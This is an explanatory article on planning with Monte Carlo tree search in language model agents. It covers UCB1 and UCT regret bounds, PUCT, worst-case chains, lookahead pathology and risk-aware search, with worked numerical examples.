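# Behavioral guarantees for language model agents that plan with tree search

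## How a language model agent plans with tree search, and what a guarantee would say

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions in a task with several steps. The program describes the situation to the model, carries out the reply as an action, and repeats until the task ends. The simplest agents perform each action as soon as the model proposes it. An agent that plans with tree search first considers several candidate actions, then several continuations of each, and uses scores to decide which branches get more computing time. The technique comes from programs for Go and other board games, along with theorems about how good the chosen move will be after a given amount of search. Similar theorems would be useful for agents because they would bound failures on new tasks, as long as their assumptions hold, whereas a benchmark only gives an average over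 tasks already tried.

### One task as a decision problem

Suppose an agent is instructed to buy a blue waterproof jacket, size medium, for under 60 dollars from an online shop. The *state* consists of the instruction, the commands the agent has issued so far and the pages it has seen. An *action* is one command, such as typing a query or clicking a link. The *transition* is the rule that determines the next state from the current state and the action. In this example, the shop's website supplies that rule. The *reward* is a number that measures success, here 1 if the agent buys a jacket that matches the instruction and 0 otherwise.

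The *value* of a state is the reward the agent can expect from there on. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, give the standard definition. For a policy π, meaning any rule for choosing actions,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, R(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The jacket task has a single reward at the end and needs no discounting, so the sum comes out as either 1 or 0 and the value is simply the probability of ending up with the right jacket.

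The agent does not have these values. Instead, it uses an *evaluator*, any model that scores how promising a state is, and these scores may be wrong. A language model called the *proposal model* suggests candidate actions. One language model often does both jobs, with different prompts.

### Choosing among uncertain options

The mathematics of this kind of search starts from a simpler problem with no tree in it. A gambler faces K slot machines, each of which pays a random amount between 0 and 1 with an unknown average. Playing the machine that looks best so far earns money now, but a better machine may have had an unlucky start. This is the multi-armed bandit problem. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, studied a rule for it named UCB1: play every machine once, and from then on play the machine $i$ with the largest

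$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}.$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the average payoff of machine $i$ so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the gambler has played it, and $t$ is the total number of plays. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the gambler plays a machine and grows slowly while the gambler plays others, so UCB1 eventually returns to every machine.

Performance on this problem has a standard measure, *regret*: the reward lost, summed over all plays, compared with always playing the best machine. Write μ* for the best machine's true average and $\Delta_i$ for the gap between it and machine $i$. Auer and colleagues proved that after any number $n$ of plays the expected regret of UCB1 is at most

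$$8\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0}\frac{\ln n}{\Delta_i} \;+\; \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_{j}\Delta_j .$$

The proof bounds how often UCB1 plays an inferior machine. UCB1 does so only if at least one of three conditions holds: the best machine's average is far below its true mean, the inferior machine's average is far above its own, or the inferior machine has been played so few times that its bonus exceeds half the gap $\Delta_i$. An inequality on averages of bounded random numbers bounds the probability of each of the first two by $t^{-4}$. The third becomes impossible after about $8\ln n/\Delta_i^2$ plays of the inferior machine.

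With a gap of 0.2, the bound allows 1,386 plays of the inferior machine out of the first 1,000, which is no restriction. Out of the first 10,000, it allows 1,846. UCB1 can do much better than its worst case, but the bound becomes restrictive only at simulation counts that language model agents rarely reach. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 to 50 simulations as typical for autonomous agents.

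### From one choice to a tree

*Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) treats each node of a search tree as a separate bandit problem. The nodes are states, the branches are actions, and an action's payoff is the reward from the rest of the path. The paper's algorithm, UCT, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). MCTS repeats four steps until it has used up its *budget*, which is the number of simulations, node expansions or model calls it is allowed.

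1. Selection: start at the root and follow a selection rule down the tree to a node with no children yet, or to an action the search has not yet tried.
2. Expansion: add one or more new nodes there.
3. Evaluation: score the new node, either with an evaluator or by playing on to the end of the task and taking the reward.
4. Backup: work the score into the running average of every action on the path back to the root.

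In state $s$, UCT selects the action $a$ with the largest

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average score of all simulations that took action $a$ in state $s$. $N(s,a)$ is the number of those simulations, $N(s)$ is the number that chose any action in $s$, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of exploration. With $c=\sqrt{2}$, this is UCB1. Backing up a score $r$ replaces $Q$ with $(N Q + r)/(N+1)$ and then raises $N$ by one.

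The bandit theorem does not automatically apply to tree search. Auer and colleagues assume that a machine's expected payoff stays the same from play to play. In a tree, a branch's expected payoff changes because the search keeps revising its choices further down. Shah and colleagues found the original convergence proof for UCT incomplete for this reason.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, used a different bonus. Its rule, PUCT, selects the action with the largest

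$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,\sqrt{N(s)}\;\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$P(s,a)$ is the probability the proposal model assigns to action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ are the same counts as in UCT, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is again an exploration constant. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) credits the idea to Christopher Rosin in 2011 and its refinement to David Silver and colleagues in 2017. PUCT is the most common selection rule among the applications collected in *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of MCTS with neural networks. The formula began as a heuristic. According to *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025), researchers justified it theoretically only later, by recasting it as a form of regularized policy optimization.

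### Four simulations by hand

Suppose the jacket agent has two first actions, typing a query (Query) and opening the category menu (Menu), and each leads to a page with two links. The table shows four simulations of UCT with $c=1$ and invented evaluator scores. Each entry in the second and third columns is an action's average plus its bonus. UCT picks untried actions first.

| Simulation | Query | Menu | Path and score | Averages afterwards |
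|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | untried | untried | Query: 0.6 | Query 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 + 0.00 | untried | Menu: 0.5 | Query 0.60, Menu 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.60 + 0.83 = 1.43 | 0.50 + 0.83 = 1.33 | Query, first link: 0.2 | Query 0.40, Menu 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.40 + 0.74 = 1.14 | 0.50 + 1.05 = 1.55 | Menu, first link: 0.9 | Query 0.40, Menu 0.70 |

The first page behind Query looked good, but its first link scored badly, so Query's average fell and the search moved to Menu. In a fifth simulation Menu leads again, 1.53 to 1.23, and the search tries Menu's second link. If that link scores 0.1, Menu's average drops to 0.50 even though its other link scored 0.9. UCT averages over everything it has tried below an action, so it can take a while to favor an action that has one good continuation among several bad ones.

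Suppose PUCT searches the same tree with $c_{\text{puct}}=1$ and a proposal model that gives Query a probability of 0.9 and Menu 0.1. The first simulation goes to Query, which then has a PUCT value of 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05. Menu, with no score yet and a small prior, has a value of 0.10. If Query's second link scores 0.3, then two simulations later the values are 0.76 for Query and 0.17 for Menu. If Query's average stays near 0.37, the search first tries Menu in its thirtieth simulation, so with a budget of twenty it never reaches the link that scored 0.9. Unlike UCT, which tries every available action once before repeating any, PUCT may never visit an action to which the proposal model gives a low probability.

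### When a language model fills the roles

Three papers from 2023 brought tree search to language models. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu et al., 2023) had GPT-4 propose and score intermediate steps and explored them with simple breadth-first and depth-first search. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023) introduced RAP, which runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) and uses the same language model to propose actions and predict their consequences. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan et al., 2023) introduced LATS, which runs MCTS in a real environment such as a website. Many later systems keep this structure but replace some of its parts, most often by using an evaluator trained for the purpose.

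The first difference from board games is that a chess program can list every legal move, while a language model has far too many possible replies to list. The search therefore samples a few, usually five per node in LATS, and ignores the rest. RAP, though, could still generate all valid moves from the rules in a puzzle about stacking blocks. When the search samples, its success depends on *coverage*, the probability that the proposal model gives to actions, or whole sequences of actions, that lead to success. If the right next step has a probability of 5%, five independent samples include it 23% of the time. If the search expands each node once, a path that needs three such steps in a row enters the tree about 1% of the time.

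Sampling also changes how PUCT should use $P(s,a)$. An action the model favours is already drawn more often, so weighting its bonus by the same probability counts that preference twice. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) derives the correction. When the draws come from the proposal model's own distribution, the formula should weight each action by its share of the draws.

Coverage matters just as much for the main alternative to tree search, *best-of-N*, which samples N complete attempts independently and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. Yao and colleagues compared the two methods on the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4 with written-out reasoning solved 4% of the games in a single attempt. Best-of-100 with a perfect evaluator solved 49%. If the chance of success had been 4% on every game, 100 attempts would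 have solved 98% of them, so the model's chance must have been far lower on many games. Tree search that kept five candidates per step solved 74%. It did better because about 60% of the single attempts had already gone wrong at the first of three steps, and a search can drop those and use its samples elsewhere.

The scores also come from new sources. Tree of Thoughts prompts the model to label a partial solution "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". RAP can use the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether a step is correct, or the share of repeated samples that agree. LATS combines a prompted score with a score for agreement among samples. Other systems train a *process reward model*, which evaluates the intermediate steps of a solution. The search can also use any of these scores for *pruning*, which drops a candidate and everything beneath it. Pruning saves budget but removes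 UCB1's safeguard. A pruned branch no longer gets a growing bonus, so a single wrong score can remove the only good path.

In practice, much of the agent's performance depends on the evaluator. When Zhou and colleagues removed the prompted score from LATS, its accuracy on HotPotQA, questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, fell from 63% to 37%. The full version also beat the best of 250 independent attempts, which reached 42%. Both methods received feedback from the environment during the search on whether a submitted answer was correct, which an agent at work would lack.

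The search can get the next state in three ways. In a mathematical argument, it adds the new step to the text, so the next state is certain. In RAP, the language model predicts the state that an action would produce. WebDreamer does the same for web pages, according to *World Models* (2026), predicting the outcome of each click before the agent makes it. LATS performs the action and observes the result. This avoids prediction errors but requires a way to return to earlier states, which is always possible with a text prompt but may not be after a completed purchase.

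### Regret, simple regret and reaching the goal

A theorem about search can bound several different quantities. The agent's user cares about the probability that the agent reaches the goal. Regret, with $I_t$ for the option tried in simulation $t$, is

$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\mu^* - \mu_{I_t}\right).$$

*Simple regret* ignores the trials and looks only at the option $J_n$ that the search recommends in the end: $r_n = \mu^* - \mu_{J_n}$.

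Simple regret is the more natural of the two measures for planning. A simulated bad purchase takes the same computing time as a simulated good one, and neither spends any money. This observation led Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) to study simple regret in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*. They also found that the two measures conflict. An algorithm with very low regret rarely tries options that look inferior, so it is slow to discover when one looked inferior only by bad luck. Under UCB1-type rules, simple regret therefore shrinks at best like a power of $1/n$, whereas trying all options equally often makes it shrink exponentially. Domshlak and Feldman (2013), in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, concluded that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for planning. That conclusion is less secure for agents with small budgets, since Bubeck and colleagues also showed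 that low-regret rules can do better when $n$ is small or moderate.

Regret and simple regret both compare the search with the best option in the tree, so both can be zero even when the agent rarely reaches its goal. Suppose Query leads to the right jacket with probability 0.02 and Menu with probability 0.01. A search that chooses Query in all of 1,000 simulations and then recommends it has zero regret and zero simple regret, but the agent still fails 98% of the time.

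Partial rewards create a second gap. WebShop, a simulated online shop, scores each purchase by the share of requested attributes the item has, and counts it as a success only if the item has all of them. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, LATS with GPT-3.5 had an average score of 75.9 and a success rate of 38%. A fine-tuned model from other work had a lower score, 67.5, but a higher success rate, 45%. The LATS test used only 50 instructions, so the seven-point difference in success could be chance, but the order of two systems can depend on whether a guarantee is about average score or success rate.

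### The links in a guarantee about goals

To conclude that an agent will probably reach its goal, one has to establish all of the following.

1. The proposal model puts at least one successful path among its candidates. No selection rule can recover an action that never entered the tree.
2. The budget suffices to find that path. In the PUCT example the path was available from the start, and twenty simulations were too few.
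3. The scores rank the path correctly, both while the search decides where to look and when the agent picks its final answer.
4. The transitions in the search match the world. MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learned its own model of each game, shows what a mismatch can do. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that in Go its play kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training. On Atari video games the gains stopped at about 100 simulations per move and then reversed slightly, presumably because the learned model was less accurate there.
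5. The reward matches what the user wanted. When LATS wrote programs, its reward was the share of passed tests, but a language model had written those tests, and a program can pass them and still fail the official ones. A *checker*, an exact test of a finished result against a written specification, removes that kind of error and leaves the question of whether the specification was right.

If each of these links has at most a 5% chance of failing, the agent has at least a 75% chance of reaching the goal. This holds even if the links are not independent, because the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing. But calculating this sum requires a number for every link, and a theorem usually gives numbers for only one or two and assumes the rest. UCT's convergence theorem assumes a complete list of actions, an accurate simulator and the right reward,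 and it covers only what happens as the budget grows.

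## UCT: convergence in the limit and its worst cases

Kocsis and Szepesvári considered tasks with at most D steps, K actions in every state and rewards between 0 and 1. They claimed that after n simulations of UCT, the expected average score at the root is within a constant times $(\ln n)/n$ of the true value, and that the probability that the search recommends a wrong action falls to zero like some power of $1/n$.

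The proof is by induction on the depth of the tree. A tree of depth one is an ordinary bandit problem, which the theorem on UCB1 covers. For a tree of depth D, assume that the result holds for all trees of depth D−1. Each action at the root leads to such a tree, so its average payoff may drift for a while, but it converges and stays close to its expected value with high probability. Kocsis and Szepesvári showed that with payoffs of this kind, UCB1 still plays an inferior action only about $\ln n$ times, plus a number that depends on how long the drift lasts. They then argued that the average payoff at the root also converges and stays close to its expected value with high probability, so the same argument applies one level up.

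Even if the proof were sound, the second claim would guarantee little after a finite number of simulations. The bound on the probability of a wrong choice is proportional to $n^{-\frac{\rho}{2}(\Delta/36)^2}$, where n is the number of simulations, Δ is the gap between the best and second-best actions, and ρ is a positive constant that the paper does not specify. With Δ = 0.2 and ρ = 1, the exponent is about −0.000015, and halving the bound takes $2^{64{,}800}$ times as many simulations.

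### Where the proof breaks

UCB1's bonus, $\sqrt{2\ln t/s}$ for an action with s plays out of t, is the right size when payoffs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The chance that their average is off by more than the bonus is then at most $t^{-4}$. Inside a tree, the distribution changes over time, and the payoffs are not independent because the search picks branches based on their earlier payoffs. Shah and colleagues traced the error to a lemma in a companion report, which needs a form of independence that these payoffs lack.

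UCB1's total payoff has heavy tails even in a plain bandit problem, so a better lemma would probably not have saved the argument. Suppose one machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, and another always pays 0.5. With probability $0.3^k$, the better machine pays nothing on its first k plays. UCB1 then plays only the other machine until the better one's exploration bonus makes up for the bad start, which takes until roughly play $e^{k/8}$. The probability of losing n plays this way is therefore about $n^{-9.6}$, which is small but shrinks as a power of n rather than exponentially. *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2022), the journal version of the repair, cites a 2009 theorem by Jean-Yves Audibert and colleagues that the problem can arise whenever the best option's worst payoffs lie below the second-best option's average. It also cites a proof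 that no rule can avoid such tails unless it knows the number of plays in advance.

In a tree, each level's total payoff is the data for the level above it. The logarithmic bonus may be large enough at the lowest level, where payoffs can be independent, but it is too small at every higher level.

### The polynomial bonus

Shah and colleagues start from a weaker assumption about the payoffs. In its simplest form, the average $\bar{X}_s$ of s payoffs from an action with limiting value μ satisfies, for every z ≥ 1,

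$$P\left(|\bar{X}_s-\mu| \ge \frac{z}{\sqrt{s}}\right) \le \frac{\beta}{z^{\xi}},$$

with constants β and ξ. A larger ξ means thinner tails. UCB1's bonus corresponds to $z=\sqrt{2\ln t}$. With ξ = 4 and t = 10,000, this assumption only limits the chance of a misleading average to β/339, whereas the original proof needs $10^{-16}$. To get the chance down to $t^{-\alpha}$, the bonus has to be $\beta^{1/\xi}\,t^{\alpha/\xi}/\sqrt{s}$. Shah and colleagues set α = ξ/4, which gives a bonus proportional to

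$$\frac{t^{1/4}}{s^{1/2}}.$$

Ignoring the constant, an action with 100 visits out of 10,000 gets a bonus of 1.00 under this rule and 0.43 under UCB1. With 100 visits out of a million, the bonuses are 3.16 and 0.53. The corrected search therefore returns to neglected actions much more often. AlphaGo Zero's bonus, proportional to $t^{1/2}/s$, also grows as a power of t. Shah and colleagues regard the resemblance as encouraging, but their theorem does not cover AlphaGo Zero's rule.

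With the new bonus the induction works. If the payoffs below a node satisfy the assumption, so does the node's own average, though with a smaller exponent, ξ/4 − 1. For a search of depth H whose evaluator is off by at most $\varepsilon_0$ at any state, the result is

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\hat V_n(s)] - V^*(s)\,\right| \;\le\; \gamma^{H}\varepsilon_0 + O(n^{-1/2}).$$

$\hat V_n(s)$ is the average score at the root after n simulations, $V^*(s)$ is the true value under the best choices, and γ is the discount factor.

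More simulations shrink only the second term. The first term is the evaluator's error, which only discounting reduces. With γ = 0.99 and ten levels, about 90% of that error remains. A task like buying the jacket has no discounting, so the bound would include the full error of an evaluator that scores unfinished paths.

The theorem requires a finite list of actions, bounded rewards, a single best action at each node and deterministic transitions. Deterministic transitions are a natural assumption for chess and written arguments, but a single best action is a less natural one for an agent on a website, where setting the size and color filters in either order leads to the same page. The theorem concerns the estimated value at the root, and a good estimate there does not by itself ensure that the best action has the highest average.

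The constants in the $O(n^{-1/2})$ bound are large. For a single level with five actions, a gap of 0.2 and rewards between −1 and 1, the main term in the bound of Shah and colleagues is at least $800/\sqrt{n}$. It takes at least 640,000 simulations to bring this term down to 1, and at least 64 million to bring it down to 0.1. Depth makes this worse because each level reduces the exponent ξ by more than three quarters. For ten levels, ξ has to start above 2.4 million at the leaves. Independent bounded payoffs satisfy the assumption for any ξ, but β grows with ξ.

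Chang (2024), in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, called corrected UCT's $n^{-1/2}$ rate dispiriting. He compared it with a cruder method that treats each complete policy as a slot machine and runs UCB1 over them all. That method's error falls like $(\ln n)/n$, which is eventually faster than $n^{-1/2}$, and it needs neither deterministic transitions nor a unique best policy. But it has to try every policy at least once, and five actions over ten deterministic steps give 9.8 million action sequences, so the comparison is not a reason to use it. The comparison does show that the theorem for corrected UCT gives no reason to expect good results from a small number of simulations. Chang concluded that UCT still lacks theoretical support for its use in practice, except as a heuristic.

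### Random transitions and rare disasters

When an action can have several outcomes, its average also varies because the search may by chance have seen too many good or bad ones. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, added a step to the induction to account for this. As long as each outcome has a fixed probability, the observed frequencies approach the true ones quickly, and the action's average keeps the tail property that the next level needs. They tested the prediction on FrozenLake, a four-by-four grid on which the agent sometimes slips. As simulations increased, the estimated value of the best action in the square next to the goal moved closer to the true value and varied less across ten runs. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) extends polynomial convergence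 to random transitions in continuous spaces, where an earlier algorithm with the same rate had required deterministic transitions.

Cömer and colleagues point out that one can calculate a sufficient number of simulations from the gap between the best action and the second best. An agent rarely knows that gap, since finding the best action is the purpose of the search. The result is also restricted to fixed probabilities, which suit a slippery grid but not a shop whose stock and prices change while the agent is browsing. Cömer and colleagues say their result does not cover settings that involve humans.

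All of these theorems concern the average reward, and a search that converges to the best average may settle on an action with a small chance of disaster. Suppose one action always costs 0.2, while another costs 0.1 in 95% of cases and 1 in the remaining 5%. The second has the lower average, 0.145, so UCT will prefer it given enough simulations. Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, replaced the average cost with the *entropic risk*

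$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda Z}\right],$$

where Z is the total cost and λ > 0 sets the aversion to risk. When λ is close to zero this is the ordinary average, and as λ grows the worst outcomes dominate. At λ = 1 the gamble has a risk of 0.17 and still beats the safe action. At λ = 25 its risk is 0.88, and the safe action wins easily.

Low entropic risk also limits the probability of a disaster. If the risk is r, the probability that the cost reaches x is at most $e^{-\lambda(x-r)}$. With λ = 25 and r = 0.5, a cost of 1 has a probability of at most about one in 270,000. An average cost of 0.5, however, would allow a cost of 1 half the time.

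Santos and colleagues proved that a version of MCTS with polynomial bonuses converges to the lowest entropic risk, again at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$. In one test, a simulated robot packs groceries into bags and may crush fragile items or spill liquids. With 5,000 simulations per search, raising λ from 1 to 25 cut accidents in 500 episodes from 40 to 7. A competing risk-averse search with no convergence theorem did about as well, as accidents fell from 40 to 5, so the improvement comes more from the objective than from the new algorithm. The bound doesn't explain the result either, because it contains a factor $e^{2\lambda R}$, where R is the largest possible cost. For λ = 25 and R = 1, this factor is about $5\times 10^{21}$.

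Risk aversion changes nothing if the reward only distinguishes success from failure, because minimizing the entropic risk is then the same as maximizing the probability of success. It matters when some failures are worse than others. It can help a shopping agent, for example, only if someone assigns a lower reward to emptying the bank account than to buying the wrong jacket.

### A chain that defeats UCT

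The convergence theorems leave their constants open, so they don't show how long convergence can take. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) answers this with an example now known as the D-chain. At each of D steps, the agent can stop or continue. Stopping at step d gives a reward of 1 − d/D, and continuing every time gives 1. With D = 10, the reward for stopping falls from 0.9 at the first step to 0 at the last. A shop with partial rewards could resemble this, with an almost correct jacket on the first page and items that match less and less well on the way to the right one.

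Coquelin and Munos asked how many simulations a search needs before it first receives the reward of 1. Their proof contained a slip in the exponents, which Orseau and Munos (2024) corrected in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*. The corrected argument for the polynomial bonus $\sqrt{\sqrt{t}/s}$, the same $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$ as above, begins by defining $m_d$ as the number of earlier simulations that continued at least $d$ times, so that $m_0$ is the total.

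1. Consider the state after d − 1 continuations. Stopping there has an average of exactly 1 − d/D. Continuing has an average of at most 1 − (d+1)/D, because the search has not yet found the reward of 1 and every other reward further down is lower still.
2. The first simulation to reach the end must prefer continuing at every state. The bonus for continuing must therefore make up a difference of at least 1/D:
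$$\sqrt{\frac{\sqrt{m_{d-1}}}{m_d}} \ge \frac{1}{D}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_{d-1}\ge\left(\frac{m_d}{D^2}\right)^2 .$$
3. Each step toward the root thus squares the number of visits, apart from the division by $D^2$. Applying the inequality d times gives
$$m_0\ge\left(\frac{m_d}{D^4}\right)^{2^d}.$$
4. This is useful only if some $m_d$ is larger than $D^4$. Continuing has the lower average, so the search can prefer it only where it has visited it no more often than stopping. The number of visits therefore at least doubles with each step toward the root, and $m_d \ge 2^{D-1-d}$.
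5. Choose d as $\lfloor D-2-4\log_2 D\rfloor$. Then $m_d$ is at least $2D^4$, and the total is at least
$$2^{\,2^{\lfloor D-2-4\log_2 D\rfloor}} .$$

Coquelin and Munos (2007) did not include the fourth step. They started the recursion from two visits near the end of the chain. From that starting point, with the correct exponents, the repeated division by $D^2$ outweighs the squaring.

Orseau and Munos applied the same reasoning to PUCT, AlphaZero's rule, with equal probabilities for both actions. They obtained $2^{2^{\lfloor D-1-2\log_2(cD)\rfloor}}$, where c is the exploration constant times the probability of each action. The table shows both formulas, with c = 2 for PUCT.

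| Depth D | Polynomial UCT needs at least | AlphaZero's rule needs at least | Leaves of a full binary tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2$ | $2^{256}$ | $2^{20}$ |
| 25 | $2^{16}$ | $2^{4{,}096}$ | $2^{25}$ |
| 30 | $2^{256}$ | $2^{131{,}072}$ | $2^{30}$ |

At depth 30, breadth-first search finishes after about a billion steps, while polynomial UCT needs more than $10^{77}$ simulations. Orseau and Munos give larger figures, such as $2^{1024}$ for polynomial UCT at depth 25, but these do not follow from their formulas. The formulas also give low estimates. At depth 25, they give $2^{16}$ simulations, but working through the inequalities one level at a time gives 2.8 trillion, far more than the 34 million leaves.

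The original UCT, with its logarithmic bonus, does even worse. The second step becomes $m_{d-1}\ge e^{m_d/(2D^2)}$, so the number of visits grows exponentially at each level, whereas polynomial UCT squares it. The formula gives $e^{32}$, or about 80 trillion, simulations at depth 16, and the exponent exceeds six trillion at depth 18.

None of this contradicts convergence, because UCT eventually finds the reward of 1, and its average reward then improves at the guaranteed rate.

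The lower bounds assume that the search keeps revisiting branches it has already finished. If stopping ends the task and outcomes are deterministic, a program can mark each ending as done and will have seen them all after D + 1 visits. Orseau and Munos note this exception and remove it by letting the tree continue forever below every action. That version is closer to what a web agent faces, since the agent can keep clicking through the wrong part of a site indefinitely.

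Coquelin and Munos also proposed safer algorithms. One enlarges the bonus exponentially with the remaining depth and avoids the double exponential. Another, Flat-UCB, treats every leaf as a separate slot machine and has a total regret of order $2^D/\Delta$ with high probability. These safeguards make search much less efficient on easy problems. If all leaves on one side of the tree have reward 1 and all those on the other have reward 0, ordinary UCT favors the better side almost at once, while the version with the enlarged bonus samples both sides about equally for a time exponential in D.

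### What the proposal model's probabilities change

Orseau and Munos gave both actions a probability of one half, whereas the point of PUCT is to use a proposal model that knows better. Their inequalities are easy to redo for a model that gives continuing a probability P at every step. With exploration constant $c_{\text{puct}}$, the second step becomes

$$m_{d-1}\ge\left(\frac{m_d+1}{c_{\text{puct}}\,P\,D}\right)^2,$$

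and the visits grow by a factor of about 1/P per level where they used to double.

A good prior makes this lower bound much smaller at realistic depths. With P = 0.9, the visits grow by only 11% per level, and for a chain of 20 steps with $c_{\text{puct}}=4$ they stay too small for the squaring to dominate, so the bound falls from $2^{256}$ to a few dozen simulations. The search could still be slow, since this is only a lower bound. Levin tree search, a different algorithm, does have an upper bound on its search effort in terms of such probabilities.

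A misleading prior is much worse than no prior. In a chain of only five steps, with $c_{\text{puct}}=1$ and P = 0.1, the search must visit the last state at least once before it finds the reward. The inequality then requires at least 16 visits to the state before that, 1,156 to the one before, 5.4 million to the state after the first step, and more than $10^{14}$ simulations at the root. With equal probabilities, the same calculation gives fewer than a hundred simulations at the root.

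This short chain matters more than the long ones for language model agents, because five steps is a common task length. A probability of 0.1 for the right action is also common, but it would be unusual for the right action to have that probability at every step and also look slightly worse than stopping each time. The D-chain is hard because the scores and, in this variant, the proposal model both favor the wrong action. An evaluator that recognized progress along the chain would help by raising the average score for continuing.

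### When more search makes the decision worse

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found a class of games in which UCT's choices get worse as the search budget grows. In these games, increasing the exploration constant, the obvious remedy for a search that explores too little, backfires. Researchers in the 1980s had observed this effect, called *lookahead pathology*, in minimax search, the classical method for chess, which assumes the best reply from each side.

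Nguyen and Ramanujan built critical win-loss games, in which two players alternate moves and every position is a win for one of them under perfect play. A player in a lost position has only losing moves. A player in a won position has at least one winning move, and each of the remaining moves is a blunder with a fixed probability, the *critical rate*. When the critical rate is 0, no move can lose a won position, and when it is 1, every won position has exactly one winning move.

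Their theorem covers games with a critical rate of 1. If UCT has a budget of N nodes and an exploration constant of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\ln N}},$$

it shows lookahead pathology even when the evaluator gives the true value of every position. The constant is so large that the bonus outweighs any difference in scores. UCT always takes the least-visited move and fills the tree layer by layer, like breadth-first search. It then compares the averages over everything below each move, and these become more and more alike. With two moves per position, the shares of positions won for the first player are:

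| Moves after the first | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the winning move | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Below the blunder | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.66 |

The difference halves with every layer while the number of positions doubles, so the deep layers dominate the average. After ten layers, with 1,023 positions below each move, the two averages differ by only 0.01. The choice can then depend on which positions the search happens to have visited in a half-filled last layer, even though a search that looked only one move ahead would have found the better move.

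For N = 10,000, the theorem requires an exploration constant of about 233,000, and nobody uses such values, so the experiments are more informative. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings, 50 moves deep, and compared UCT's accuracy after 10 simulations with its accuracy after up to 100,000. They drew the evaluator's scores from the distribution that the chess program Stockfish gives for won and lost positions. At a critical rate of 1, accuracy fell with more search for every exploration constant and number of moves tested. At 0.9, this decline was clearest with many moves per position and large exploration constants, and at 0.5 it almost vanished.

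Chess positions can be about as unforgiving as these games. In 40 to 50% of the positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move lost the advantage. However, they did not show that UCT gets worse with more search in chess, and they found few signs of pathology in another family of artificial games.

The mechanism also requires an opponent. In a game, a blunder still leads to many won positions because the opponent can blunder too. In a deterministic task with a single agent, a wrong action is one from which no path leads to the goal, so a perfect evaluator scores everything below it as 0, and the right action always has a higher average. If language model agents do worse with a larger search budget, evaluator errors are a more likely cause than this mechanism.

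Averaging can still hurt a single agent whose evaluator is imperfect. Suppose each state has two actions and only one path leads to success. After ten layers, the average value below the right action is only 0.01, compared with 0 below the wrong one. An evaluator that overrates states below the wrong action by 0.02 would make that action look better.

### Why UCT works anyway

UCT has been successful in Go and many other domains despite these worst cases. Domshlak and Feldman, who argued against using it, acknowledged that it was behind nearly all the recent successes of Monte Carlo planning. In Kocsis and Szepesvári's own tests, UCT already seemed to do better than any of the bounds. On random game trees with B moves per position and depth D, the number of simulations it needed to find the right move grew roughly like $B^{D/2}$, the square root of the number of leaves. That is about as good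 as alpha-beta search, the standard pruning method for such games. UCT was even faster if a small error rate was acceptable. For these tests they had adjusted the bonus to the depth of the node, so the algorithm they tested was not exactly the one in the theorem.

In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) argued that researchers should study trees on which UCT works instead of worst cases. They first had UCT play chess without any chess knowledge, scoring positions by random play to the end of the game. It earned 74 to 96% of the possible points against minimax searches that used the same kind of scores and about the same number of nodes, and its lead grew with the search budget. When both sides were given a good evaluator, UCT with 50,000 simulations was only about as strong as a minimax search two moves deep. UCT's convergence theorem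 applied equally to both tests, so it cannot explain the difference in results.

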